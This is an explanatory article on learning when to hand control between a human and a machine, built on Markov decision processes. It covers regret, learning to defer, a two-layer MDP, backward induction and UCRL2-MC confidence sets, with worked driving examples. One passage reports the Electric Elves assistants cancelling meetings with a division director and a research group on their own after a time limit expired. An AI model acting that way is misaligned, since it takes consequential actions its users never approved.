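# Learning when to switch control between humans and machines in Markov decision processes

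## The problem of choosing who acts at each step

A switching policy is a rule that decides whether a human or a machine acts at each step of a task. The subject is related to both reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions with uncertain results, and older work on robots and software assistants that can ask a person for help. The usual example is a car that can drive itself part of the time.

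Suppose a machine drives almost perfectly on empty roads, the only kind it was trained on, but poorly in traffic. A human driver makes small mistakes everywhere but handles traffic better, so neither should drive the whole way. Balazadeh, De and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team*, simulated a road with these two drivers. Their "human" is a short program that estimates the penalty for each of the three cells the car could enter next, with a random error, and steers for the one with the lowest estimate. Most of the evidence in this field also comes from experiments without human participants.

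Each change of control adds to the driver's mental load, so Balazadeh and colleagues want a rule that picks the pattern with fewer changes when two patterns have equal performance and equal human driving time. Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, also describes safety risks. Drivers who do not scan a curve some 5 to 8 seconds before they reach it fail to slow down enough, and someone who has just taken the wheel may not have had that time. A transfer in fairly dense traffic can itself be dangerous, yet that is where human skill is most valuable. A good rule would therefore have to take future conditions into account and hand over before traffic gets dense.

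### States, costs and regret

The standard tool for looking ahead is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and costs.

A state describes the situation at one step. In the simulated road it has five entries: the traffic level, the type of cell the car is on, and the types of the three cells it could enter next. For example, a state could be "light traffic, on the road, stone ahead to the left, a car straight ahead, grass to the right". The actions are left, straight and right, and the car moves forward whichever one the driver picks. Being on a road cell costs 0, on grass 2, on stone 4, and on a cell with another car 10. The process is "Markov" because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the car got there.

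An agent is a human or machine that can be in control. An agent's policy is the set of probabilities with which it takes each action in each state. If the driver in the state above steers right nine times in ten and left otherwise, the driver's policy in that state is to steer right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1.

The value of a state, or expected cost-to-go, is the average total cost from now until the end of the task. For a policy π and a task of L steps,

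$$V_t^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{L} c(s_\tau,a_\tau)\;\middle|\;s_t=s\right].$$

With one step left after this one, the driver's cost-to-go in the example is 0 for the current road cell, plus 0.9 × 2 for probably hitting grass, plus 0.1 × 4 for possibly hitting stone: 2.2 in all. For longer tasks the same sum works backwards from the last step, since the cost-to-go today equals today's cost plus the average cost-to-go tomorrow. (Much of the literature maximises rewards instead of minimising costs. Only the sign differs.)

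These calculations require the probabilities, which the switcher does not have when it starts with a new driver. It has to learn them over repeated runs of the task, called episodes, and K episodes of L steps make T = KL steps. During those runs the switcher must choose between exploiting the data it already has and exploring, which here means giving control to an agent in situations where little is known about what that agent will do. Exploration happens on the road with a real driver, so it can hurt people if it goes badly.

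Regret is the running total of that payment. It adds up, over all episodes, the expected cost of the policy in use minus the expected cost of the best switching policy:

$$R(T)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\text{expected cost of }\pi_k-\text{expected cost of }\pi^{*}\big).$$

The growth rate of total regret is what matters. Suppose that leaving the machine in control throughout adds 2 to the regret in each episode, compared with the best switching policy, while a learner's total regret after K episodes is 20 times the square root of K.

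| Episodes | Regret, machine always drives | Regret, learner | Learner's average per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 20,000 | 0.02 |

The machine's regret grows linearly because every episode adds the same excess. The learner's regret grows sublinearly, so its average excess per episode shrinks towards zero, although after 100 episodes it has done no better than the machine. In their simulation, Balazadeh and colleagues found that regret grew linearly for either driver alone and more and more slowly for the algorithms that learned to switch.

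Any unchanging policy that falls short of the best one, even slightly, produces a straight regret curve, so a straight line does not show that a driver is bad. The slope measures how far short the policy falls. Regret is measured against the best way of switching between these particular agents, so if both of them drive into stones, a switcher with almost no regret will still drive into stones.

### Deferring a single case

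A simpler version of the problem has no sequence in it. A classifier looks at one case, say a medical scan, and either gives its own answer or passes the case to an expert. Researchers call this learning to defer. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, state the usual objective: keep the average loss low, counting the classifier's loss on the cases it keeps and the expert's on the cases it passes on, plus a fixed cost c for each referral. If the classifier is already built and only the referral rule is open, the best rule is short. Defer when

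$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss of the classifier}-\text{loss of the expert}\;\big|\;\text{this case}\big]\;\ge\;c.$$

If the classifier would be wrong on such a case 30% of the time and the expert 10%, the expert's advantage is 0.20. The case goes to the expert if the referral cost is 0.15, but stays with the classifier if it is 0.25. Soen and colleagues trace the rule to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to answer, which did not specify who would handle the declined cases. In 2018, Madras and colleagues included the expert in the training.

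This rule is a good one for the setting it covers. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes the founding formulations as offline supervised learning, in which the rule is learned from a fixed set of labelled cases and judged by its error rate on new ones. These formulations assume that one case does not affect the next, which is hard to believe when the expert is a person with a queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* deals with experts of limited capacity, where the cost of a referral depends on the state of the system rather than being a constant c. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and Nguyen, 2026) objects that existing methods treat human performance as static, and adds the person's accumulated workload to the description of each case. The problem then becomes an MDP, because every referral tires the expert for the cases that follow.

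### What a sequence adds

In driving, the steps depend on each other even if the driver never tires, because whoever steers now determines which lane the car is in a moment later. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, call the one-shot rules "myopic" because they ignore this kind of dependence. In their medical illustration, a machine's policy recommends staying with pills while the clinician would switch to an injection. Referring the patient to the clinician too late may result in irreversible harm, while doing so too early uses up the clinician's time.

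On the simulated road, a myopic rule, which compares the two drivers on the current step alone, can fail badly. The environment cost depends only on the cell the car already occupies, so it is the same whoever is driving and gives no reason to prefer either driver. Suppose the machine is about to steer into a lane with an expected cost-to-go of 6, the person would steer into one with a cost-to-go of 2, and a handover costs 1. The handover adds 1 to the cost of the current step with no immediate benefit, but when all later steps are counted, it reduces the expected total from 6 to 3. Including the cost of the next cell in the myopic rule would still leave out the cell after that, and including every later cell would give the cost-to-go.

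Switching costs also differ from the referral cost c, which a classifier incurs for every case it passes on. A car incurs a switching cost only when control changes hands, and the new driver can then stay in control for as long as that is useful. Suppose the person saves 0.3 per step in traffic and each handover costs 1, so that handing over to the person and back costs 2. A rule that weighed the full 2 against each step's saving would never hand over. That is correct for two steps of traffic, where the total saving is only 0.6, but wrong for ten steps, where it is 3. If the person is already driving when the traffic begins, no handover to them is needed, and it may be worth keeping them in control even for the two steps. The right choice therefore depends on how long the traffic is likely to last and on who acted last, so a switching policy needs both the state and the previous agent as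 inputs. Balazadeh and colleagues model this as a 2-layer MDP, with separate costs for what happens on the road, for each agent's time in control and for each change of control.

### Earlier work on adjustable autonomy

Researchers in robotics and multi-agent systems had been studying transfers of control for years under the name adjustable autonomy, in which a system varies its independence during a task by passing decisions to people and taking them back. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes the most instructive case, Electric Elves, a set of software assistants that rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and found speakers for a research group at the University of Southern California in the early 2000s.

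The first version of the assistants learned from examples. Each assistant asked its user what to do and whether to decide alone next time, and fitted one decision tree to each kind of answer. When the tree passed a decision to the user, the assistant waited indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The developers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant acted by itself. In daily use, one assistant then cancelled a meeting with the division director, another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out, and a third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. The third assistant applied its learned rule correctly at each step, but it could not take into account that 50 small delays are worse than one long one.

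Scerri and colleagues replaced the trees with an MDP that planned over whole sequences of actions, such as "ask the user, wait, delay the meeting by 15 minutes". Its model included probabilities that the user would reply in time, penalties for keeping others waiting, and a penalty for each transfer of control, which was higher for a message to a phone than for a dialog box on a screen. The system ran around the clock for months and by their account made consistently sensible decisions. Such use with real people is rare in this area, though the users included the developers and there was no controlled comparison. The MDP's designers specified its model instead of having it learn from data, because they thought the trees might eventually have learned good rules, but only from a very large amount of data.

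Most later work also plans with models supplied in advance. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy* (Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2010) models a robot and its human supervisor with one MDP each and computes a joint plan from the two. The supervisor can take over only at the highest level of attention, and attention rises one level at a time, so the robot must request help early. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014) likewise combines given models of the operator and the controller with a model of the operator's attention. *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) considers cars that can drive themselves only on some roads, and allows for transfers that fail because the driver is distracted.

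*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) is a partial exception. Its system learns during operation how likely the human is to approve, veto or override its actions, and where the human takes the vehicle after an override. It must also get a person's permission before it tries a level of autonomy not yet allowed. But it starts with a model of the environment. Balazadeh and colleagues add a guarantee on regret when the agents' behaviour and the environment's response are both unknown.

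### What the basic theory assumes

That guarantee relies on the simplifying assumption that exactly one agent acts at each step. The basic theory therefore does not cover driving systems that use blended shared control, in which, as *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes it, the car continuously merges the driver's input with its own. The theory also assumes that handovers take effect immediately and never fail, whereas Mouaddib and colleagues and Wray and colleagues had included delay and failure in their models. Balazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system might need to represent the different reaction times of people and machines.

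The switcher observes the state, which on the simulated road includes the traffic level and the type of every cell the car could enter next. The state does not include whether the driver is looking at the road, which a real car would have to estimate from noisy sensors. The number of states and actions is finite, as is the length of an episode. The switcher is given all the costs in advance and has to learn only the probabilities.

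Finally, each agent's policy is fixed and Markovian, which means that in the same state an agent always acts with the same probabilities, whatever happened before. This assumption is reasonable for a machine whose training is over but doubtful for people. Zilberstein notes that human competence changes as people learn and that they need time to switch context, and *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (Straitouri, Singla and colleagues, 2021) warns that the switching itself may make a person's decisions worse. Adding information to the state sometimes solves the problem. For example, if a driver is clumsy for the first few seconds after taking the wheel, their policy is not Markovian when the state describes only the road, but it is when the state also records how long ago they took over. However, every entry added to the state multiplies the number of situations in which the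 switcher has to learn what the driver will do.

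## The formal model and the best switching policy when everything is known

In the model of Balazadeh and colleagues, every step of a task runs in the same order. The system is in a state $s_t$, and some agent $d_{t-1}$ has just acted. The switching policy takes these two facts and returns the agent who acts next, $d_t$. That agent draws an action $a_t$ from its own policy, and the environment responds with the next state:

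$$d_t=\pi_t(s_t,d_{t-1}),\qquad a_t\sim p_{d_t}(\cdot\mid s_t),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim p(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Here $p_d(a\mid s)$ is the probability that agent $d$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ follows. The subscript on $\pi_t$ allows the rule to differ between steps of an episode, even when the state is the same. The first step also needs a previous agent, so an episode starts from a pair $(s_1,d_0)$.

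The switcher chooses a driver before the driver acts. Even if a human driver is known to steer right nine times in ten in a given state, the switcher cannot wait to see the steering and then veto it. Each agent's policy is fixed, and the switcher chooses only which agent acts next. In the competence-aware systems of Basich and colleagues, by contrast, the planner chooses both an action and a level of autonomy at every step.

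A team can have any number of agents. The model represents each agent, human or machine, as a table of action probabilities, and it does not mark which agents are human.

### What a designer can price

Over an episode of $L$ steps, the system pays

$$c(\tau\mid s_1,d_0)=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\big[c_e(s_t,a_t)+c_c(d_t)+c_x(d_t,d_{t-1})\big],$$

where $\tau$ is the full record of states, agents and actions. The environment cost $c_e$ depends on the state and the action, the control cost $c_c$ on who is acting, and the switching cost $c_x$ on who is acting and who acted before. If nobody new takes over, the switching cost is zero. The best switching policy is the one with the lowest average total over all the ways an episode can go.

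In one of Balazadeh and colleagues' simulated settings, each step of human driving costs 0.2, machine driving costs nothing, and each change of driver costs 0.1. Suppose a four-step drive begins with the machine in control and spends one step on grass, which costs 2. If the machine drives the first two steps and the human the last two, the total is 2 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 2.5. If they alternate, starting with the machine, there are three changes of driver and the total is 2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 2.7.

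Only the ratios between these costs matter, since multiplying them all by ten would not change the best policy. With the values above, ten steps of human driving are as bad as one step on grass. A designer who finds that ratio unreasonable should change it. For the control cost, only the differences between agents matter, because some agent is in control at every step and any amount common to all agents is added whichever one is chosen.

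The control cost sets how much of the work each agent does. Balazadeh and colleagues want this division to be adjustable because the tolerable load differs between applications, and they cite the European Union's 2006 regulation on drivers' hours. Raising the cost of human control and recomputing the best policy cannot increase the average amount of human control. If it did, the new policy would have to reduce other costs by enough to offset the extra human steps at the higher control cost. It would then also have beaten the old policy at the lower control cost, which contradicts the old policy being the best. The same argument applies to the switching cost and the average number of switches, if every switch has the same cost.

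The simulations by Balazadeh and colleagues are consistent with this. After thousands of episodes, the policy their algorithm learned gave control to the simulated human more often in heavy traffic when both penalties were zero than when they were 0.2 and 0.1.

A control cost is an imprecise way to limit human control, though. A designer who wants the person to drive at most three steps in ten has to try different costs until the average is low enough, and a single episode with heavy traffic may still exceed the limit. The control cost also doesn't vary with circumstances, such as how long the person has been driving. Basich and colleagues let the cost of human help vary with the state, the action and the level of autonomy just used, which is more realistic but requires the designer to choose many more numbers.

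The switching cost can depend on the direction of the handover. Handing control to a distracted driver may warrant a higher cost than handing it from an alert driver to the machine. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, likewise assign separate costs to takeovers by the human and by the machine, to represent factors such as cognitive load.

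Current work on supervising AI agents uses models with similar components. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) model a project that passes between a reliable but expensive human and a cheaper AI agent whose errors tend to come in clusters. Their objective weighs the project's benefits against operating costs, the cost of checking the AI's work, risk, and a penalty for each handoff, which discourages repeated handoffs. They tested the resulting policies in synthetic experiments.

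### Why the previous controller is part of the state

Giving the person control of the next step incurs a switching cost only if the machine controlled the previous one. The expected cost-to-go therefore depends on both the current state $s_t$ and the previous controller $d_{t-1}$.

Control engineers met the same problem in systems that switch between operating modes. Heydari (2014), in *Feedback Solution to Optimal Switching Problems with Switching Cost*, compares the active mode to the position of the gear stick in a manual car, which is part of the car's physical state, like its speed. His earlier methods had no switching cost, and in extreme cases their solutions switched at every time step. He had tried various ways to make switching less frequent, but these moved the solution away from the optimum and could destabilise the system. Adding a switching cost was cleaner, but it made the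 cost-to-go depend on the previous mode, which the earlier methods did not take as an input.

The only history the switcher needs is which agent was in control at the previous step, because each term in the cost sum involves at most two neighbouring steps. With two agents there are 1,024 possible sequences of drivers over ten steps, but the number of situations to plan for only doubles, from about 1,875 states on the simulated road to about 3,750 pairs of state and previous driver. Heydari contrasts his approach with a method in which the number of cost functions to learn was the number of modes raised to the power of the iteration, which gives $3^{100}$ functions for three modes at the hundredth iteration.

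### From an ordinary MDP to a 2-layer MDP

With the pair $(s_t,d_{t-1})$ as its state, the problem is an ordinary MDP, whose "actions" are the choices of agent. This is the augmented MDP. If the switching policy picks agent $d'$ in state $s$, then $d'$ becomes the previous agent for the step after, and the probability that state $s'$ comes next is

$$P(s'\mid s,d')=\sum_{a}p_{d'}(a\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a).$$

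The sum covers every action that agent might take and every road state that might follow. The immediate cost is the environment cost averaged over that agent's possible actions, plus the control and switching costs.

Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can work on this augmented MDP, but the sum combines the driver's habits with the road's behaviour, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. Suppose that on a slippery stretch, steering right puts the car on the grass with probability 0.8 and steering left with probability 0.3. A driver who steers right nine times in ten ends up on the grass with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, and the algorithm would learn the 0.75. For a new driver who steers right only half the time, the correct probability is 0.55, but nobody can calculate that from the 0.75 alone. The first driver would also end up on the grass with probability 0.75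 on a road where steering made no difference, and on that road the new driver's probability would be 0.75 too.

Balazadeh and colleagues avoid this by splitting each step in two. In their 2-layer MDP, choosing an agent leads to an intermediate state, made up of the current state and the action the agent took. The environment's response then leads from the intermediate state to the next state.

| | Switching layer | Action layer |
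|---|---|---|
| Starts from | State and previous agent, $(s_t,d_{t-1})$ | State and action, $(s_t,a_t)$ |
| What happens | The switching policy picks $d_t$, who acts | The environment responds |
| Probabilities | $p_{d_t}(a_t\mid s_t)$ | $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ |
| Cost | $c_c(d_t)+c_x(d_t,d_{t-1})$ | $c_e(s_t,a_t)$ |
| Ends in | $(s_t,a_t)$ | $(s_{t+1},d_t)$ |

Both models assign the same expected cost to every switching policy, so the designer can use either when all the probabilities are known. The split matters for learning because when the machine steers left in some state, what happens next is also evidence about what would happen if the human steered left there. In the augmented MDP, that observation counts only towards predictions about the machine.

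The 2-layer model's advantage over the augmented MDP is clearer when a new driver is added than it is for a single team. The simulated road has three actions and two drivers, so the 2-layer model needs a distribution over next states for each of 5,625 state-action pairs, while the augmented MDP needs one for each of 3,750 state-driver pairs. When a new driver is added, the augmented MDP needs 1,875 new distributions over all possible next states, while the 2-layer model needs 1,875 distributions over just three actions and can reuse its existing distributions over next states.

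### Working backwards from the last step

If the agents' policies and the environment's probabilities are all known, there is nothing to explore, and the best switching policy is a matter of calculation. Let $v_t(s,d)$ be the lowest possible expected cost from step $t$ to the end, when the state is $s$ and agent $d$ acted last. Then

$$v_t(s,d)=\min_{d'\in D}\Big[c_c(d')+c_x(d',d)+\sum_{a}p_{d'}(a\mid s)\Big(c_e(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{t+1}(s',d')\Big)\Big],$$

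with $v_{L+1}=0$ everywhere, because nothing costs anything after the end. The agent $d'$ that achieves the minimum is the best choice for that step, state and previous agent. (Balazadeh and colleagues state the recursion for the harder case in which each probability is known only to lie within a confidence set. This is what remains when every set contains a single distribution.)

Backward induction starts at the last step, where there is no future to account for and each option can be evaluated on that step alone. This gives $v_L$, which is all that is required from later steps to solve the step before, and the calculation continues this way back to the first step. On the simulated road, with ten steps, it fills a table of 37,500 entries, each requiring a comparison of two numbers. Checking every candidate policy would be infeasible, since there are $2^{37{,}500}$.

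The previous agent $d$ appears on the right-hand side only in the switching cost. Let $Q_t(s,d')$ be everything else in the square brackets, which is the expected cost of giving $d'$ control now and choosing optimally afterwards. With two agents, the best policy is to switch if the $Q$ of the agent in control exceeds the $Q$ of the other by more than the switching cost.

### Clear and busy traffic over three steps

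The following example has three steps and is small enough to work through by hand. Traffic is either clear or busy, and from one step to the next it stays the same with probability 0.9, whatever the driver does. Each step of machine driving has a cost of 0 in clear traffic and 4 in busy traffic. Each step of human driving has a cost of 1 in either kind of traffic. Each change of driver adds a cost of 1.5.

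These step costs combine environment and control costs. For instance, the human might always keep a safe distance, which has an environment cost of 0 but a control cost of 1 for the effort. The machine might have a control cost of 0 but always drive too close to the car ahead, which has an environment cost of 0 when the road is clear and 4 when it is busy.

Step 3 is the last step, so only immediate costs matter. If traffic is busy and the machine has been driving, leaving it in control costs 4, while bringing in the human costs 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, so the human should take over. If traffic is clear and the machine has been driving, it should carry on at a cost of 0. If traffic is clear and the human has been driving, carrying on costs 1 and handing back to the machine costs 1.5, so the human should carry on.

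Step 2 uses these results. Suppose that traffic is clear and the human is in control. Handing back costs 1.5 now and nothing for the step itself. At step 3, traffic will still be clear with probability 0.9, at no further cost, and busy with probability 0.1, which leads to the cost of 2.5 just calculated. The total is 1.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 1.75. If the human carries on, the cost is 1 for this step and 1 for the next, or 2.00. Handing back pays. The full solution, with the cheaper option in bold, is:

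| Step | Traffic | Who drove last | Cost if machine drives | Cost if human drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | clear | machine | **0** | 2.5 |
| 3 | clear | human | 1.5 | **1** |
| 3 | busy | machine | 4 | **2.5** |
| 3 | busy | human | 5.5 | **1** |
| 2 | clear | machine | **0.25** | 3.5 |
| 2 | clear | human | **1.75** | 2 |
| 2 | busy | machine | 6.25 | **3.5** |
| 2 | busy | human | 7.75 | **2** |
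| 1 | clear | machine | **0.575** | 4.275 |
| 1 | clear | human | **2.075** | 2.775 |
| 1 | busy | machine | 7.175 | **4.475** |
| 1 | busy | human | 8.675 | **2.975** |

In clear traffic at step 3, the best choice is to leave whoever is driving in control. A rule based only on traffic could not do this, because it would have to assign the same driver every time. Assigning the machine would waste 0.5 whenever the human was already driving, and assigning the human would waste 2.5 whenever the machine was. Under the best policy, the human can be driving in clear traffic at step 3 if traffic was busy at step 2 and then cleared.

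The same thing happens in tasks with no end. Xia and Yao (2026), in *Optimal Two-Mode Switching with Setup Costs for a Controlled Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Process*, study an infinite-horizon problem with two operating modes and a fixed cost for each switch. Their example is an advertising campaign that can run at high or low intensity while public goodwill drifts randomly. For some parameter values, they prove that the best policy has two thresholds. It switches to high intensity when goodwill reaches the upper threshold, switches back to low intensity when goodwill falls to the lower one, and keeps the current mode in between. For other values, the best policy never switches after the start.

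A simple bound explains why, in some situations, whichever driver is in control should keep it. The system can incur the switching cost once and then proceed as if the other agent had been in control all along. The best achievable costs for the two possible previous drivers therefore differ by at most the switching cost. In the example, they differ by exactly 1.5 wherever one driver should give up control. In clear traffic at step 3, they differ by only 1, so the current driver should stay in control.

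Whether to switch also depends on the number of steps left. In clear traffic, handing control to the machine costs 1.5 and saves 1 on the current step. At step 3, the last step, there is no further saving, so the switch is not worthwhile. At step 2, the machine also saves an average of 0.75 on the next step (the human would cost 1 and the machine 0.25, including the risk of busy traffic), which brings the total saving to 1.75. At step 1, the total is 2.2. A longer task would increase the saving, but only up to a limit, because clear traffic lasts ten steps on average. If the switching cost is above that limit, the human should keep driving in clear traffic however long the task is.

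This dependence on the deadline is right if the task really ends after step 3. If the drive continues and the designer has split it into episodes only for convenience, the policy will needlessly leave the human at the wheel near the end of each episode. Heydari's cost function includes a final cost that depends on which mode is active at the end, which could fix this. In the traffic example, a final cost of 0.6 for finishing with the human in control would raise the cost of carrying on at step 3 from 1 to 1.6, so handing control back to the machine, at 1.5, would be better. Balazadeh and colleagues instead set the value after the last step to zero for every agent.

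### The 2020 version

The published paper starts with the case where the probabilities are unknown. Its first version, *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, February 2020), started with an easier problem. It considered one human and one machine, assumed that both policies were known, and solved the problem by backward induction. The switching policy was allowed to choose at random between the human and the machine, but the paper proved that it never needs to. The cost of a random choice is an average of the costs of the two options, so it cannot be less than the lower of the two.

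They also pointed out that the human's policy need not be fully known, because the recursion uses it only to compute two averages in each situation: the expected cost of the current step and the expected cost-to-go afterwards. One can estimate both from that person's past driving data, without an explicit model of how they drive. The data would still have to include the situations that matter. If a person has always left heavy traffic to the machine, for example, there is no data on how they handle it.

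The simulations used a road of three lanes and ten rows. The human and machine drivers both estimated the costs of the cells ahead with random errors, and the machine's errors were larger, with a noise level of 4 against the human's 1. But if any of the three cells ahead contained a car, the simulated human panicked and drove into it with probability 0.4. On roads without traffic, the best policy left the human in control most of the time when human control had a cost of 0.2 per step rather than 0.6. On roads with traffic, it gave control to the machine whenever there was a risk of a crash.

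In the 2022 simulations, the two agents' roles are roughly reversed, and the policy gives control to the opposite agent. Neither result is evidence about real drivers, because the recursion finds the best use of the strengths and weaknesses that the programmers gave the two agents. The 2020 paper itself calls the human's dominance on empty roads unsurprising, given its setup.

The best policy used the human less and switched less often when the human's errors were larger. With positive penalties on human control and on switching, it relied entirely on the machine once the human's noise level reached 3. At that level, the human still judged the road better than the machine did, but not by enough to make up for the panic and the two penalties.

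They also compared two ways of describing the state. The first treated every cell of a particular road as a state, which gave only 30 states but a policy that was useless on any other road. The second used the cell types that a sensor would report, as in the 2022 simulations but without the traffic level, which gave about 256 states and a policy that worked on every road of the same type. They found no noticeable difference in the routes the car took.

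The second half of the 2020 paper assumes that the machine's policy and the road's response to each action are known, so the learner only has to learn the human's policy. The published version drops both assumptions and allows teams of any size.

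## Learning to switch when both agents and the environment are unknown

Backward induction requires knowing how each driver steers and how the road responds. With a new driver on an unfamiliar road, the switching algorithm has to estimate both from the drives it supervises. Balazadeh and colleagues do this with UCRL2-MC, a version of the general learning algorithm UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer introduced in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2010). "MC" stands for multiple confidence sets, because the algorithm keeps one family of error margins for the agents' behaviour and another for the environment's.

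Before each episode, UCRL2-MC estimates all the probabilities from past episodes and works out how far off each estimate could be. It then computes a switching policy, assuming the probabilities take the most favourable values within those margins. The agents drive the whole episode under that policy, and the algorithm records what happened to update its estimates.

The original UCRL2 is for tasks that continue indefinitely, so it needs a rule for when to recompute its policy. It does this once the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. It also has to learn the rewards. UCRL2-MC works in episodes of fixed length, so the switching policy never changes in the middle of a drive. It is given the costs in advance, so it only has to learn probabilities.

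### Counts and estimates

After every step, the algorithm updates four kinds of counter. For each state $s$, it counts how often agent $d$ was in control there, $N(s,d)$, and how often that agent then took action $a$, $N(s,d,a)$. It also counts how often anyone took action $a$ in that state, $N'(s,a)$, and how often state $s'$ came next, $N'(s,a,s')$. The estimates are simple proportions:

$$\hat p_d(a\mid s)=\frac{N(s,d,a)}{N(s,d)},\qquad \hat p(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{N'(s,a,s')}{N'(s,a)}.$$

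If the human has driven in some state 20 times and steered right 18 times, the estimated probability that the human steers right there is 0.9. If the machine has also steered right there 12 times, the algorithm can use all 30 cases to estimate where steering right leads.

Where the algorithm has no data, it starts from equal probabilities, which means one third for each action and 1/1,875 for each next state on the simulated road. These starting values matter little because the error margin around them is wide enough to include every possible distribution.

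### How wide the error margins are

The algorithm measures the distance between two distributions with the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For example, the L1 distance between (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2, 0) is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. The distance ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 2, for distributions with no outcome in common.

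A confidence set contains every distribution within a certain distance, the radius, of the estimate. Just before episode $k$, the radius for agent $d$ in state $s$ is

$$\beta_D^k(s,d)=\sqrt{\frac{2\log\!\big(((k-1)L)^7\,|S||D|\,2^{|A|+1}/\delta\big)}{\max\{1,N_k(s,d)\}}},$$

and the radius for the environment's response to action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\beta^k(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2\log\!\big(((k-1)L)^7\,|S||A|\,2^{|S|+1}/\delta\big)}{\max\{1,N'_k(s,a)\}}}.$$

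Here $|S|$, $|A|$ and $|D|$ are the numbers of states, actions and agents, and δ is the error level the designer chooses. Both radii shrink as the inverse square root of the number of visits, so halving a radius takes about four times as many visits.

The powers of 2 come from a standard inequality. After $n$ observations of something with $m$ possible outcomes, the probability that the estimate has an L1 error of ε or more is at most $2^m e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. An L1 error of ε means that, for some group of outcomes, the observed frequency is too high by ε/2. There are $2^m$ possible groups, and the bound covers an error in any of them. A driver's three possible actions make eight groups, and the road's 1,875 possible next states make $2^{1875}$.

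The logarithm includes the other terms so that all the confidence sets are correct at the same time and stay correct as episodes accumulate. After $t$ steps, the probability that at least one set misses the true distribution is at most $\delta/t^6$. With $\delta = 0.1$ and 10,000 past steps, this bound is $10^{-25}$.

The following radii are for the simulated road, with 1,875 states, three actions, two agents, episodes of ten steps, 1,000 past episodes and δ = 0.1.

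| Visits | Radius for an agent | Radius for the environment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.94 | 16.6 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 5.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.39 | 1.66 |

A radius of 2 or more rules nothing out. The radius for a driver's behaviour in a state falls below 2 after about 39 visits, but the radius for the road's response to an action takes about 690. After 1,000 visits, the driver's radius is down to 0.39 and the driver's habits in that state are fairly clear, while the road's response could still be almost anything. The environment is much harder to learn than the agents, because its radius would take nearly 18 times as many visits to reach 0.39.

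In this example, 1,000 episodes contain 10,000 steps. There are 5,625 state-action pairs, so the average pair gets fewer than two visits, far below 1,000.

Accepting a higher error level δ barely shrinks the radii. The logarithm in the environment's radius is about 1,376, of which about 1,300 comes from the number of possible next states and only 2.3 from δ. The logarithm in an agent's radius is about 78, and more than four fifths of it comes from the number of past steps.

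Part of the difficulty is that UCRL2-MC treats states as labels and ignores what they describe. On the simulated road, steering left takes the car to the cell on the left, whose type is already part of the current state. The next state adds only the traffic level and the types of up to three more cells, so at most 192 states can follow any given action. If the algorithm were given this set of states, the same formula would give a radius of about 0.65 after 1,000 visits instead of 1.66. But it has to learn from data, separately in every state, that steering left leads to the cell on the left.

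In 2020, Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues assumed that the road's response was known, which left out the harder part of the learning problem. Unlike the drivers, the road is the same for every team, so several teams can pool their data about it. UCRL2-MC has its clearest advantage over UCRL2 when teams share data in this way.

### Planning with the most favourable probabilities

UCRL2-MC could plan with its estimates as they are. Instead, it looks for the lowest expected cost that any switching policy could achieve under any probabilities in the confidence sets. Balazadeh and colleagues prove that backward induction finds it:

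$$v_t^k(s,d)=\min_{d'\in D}\Big[c_c(d')+c_x(d',d)+\min_{p_{d'}}\sum_a p_{d'}(a\mid s)\Big(c_e(s,a)+\min_{p}\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{t+1}^k(s',d')\Big)\Big].$$

This is the recursion for known probabilities with two extra minimisations. The inner one picks the road's most favourable response to each action, and the outer one picks the agent's most favourable behaviour. As before, $v_{L+1}^k=0$, and the agent $d'$ with the lowest total takes the next step.

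The proof depends on each state, agent and step having its own confidence set. A favourable choice from one set then never limits the choice from another, so the algorithm can make the choices one at a time, working backwards from the last step. As a result, the plan may assume different habits for the same driver at steps 3 and 4, even in the same state. No driver with fixed habits could behave like that, so the planned cost can be lower than for any single driver in the confidence sets.

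Each minimisation has a simple solution, which Jaksch and colleagues take from Strehl and Littman's *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (2008). The algorithm sorts the outcomes from lowest to highest cost. It adds half the radius to the probability of the first outcome, up to a maximum of 1, and then removes the same amount from the others, starting with the last.

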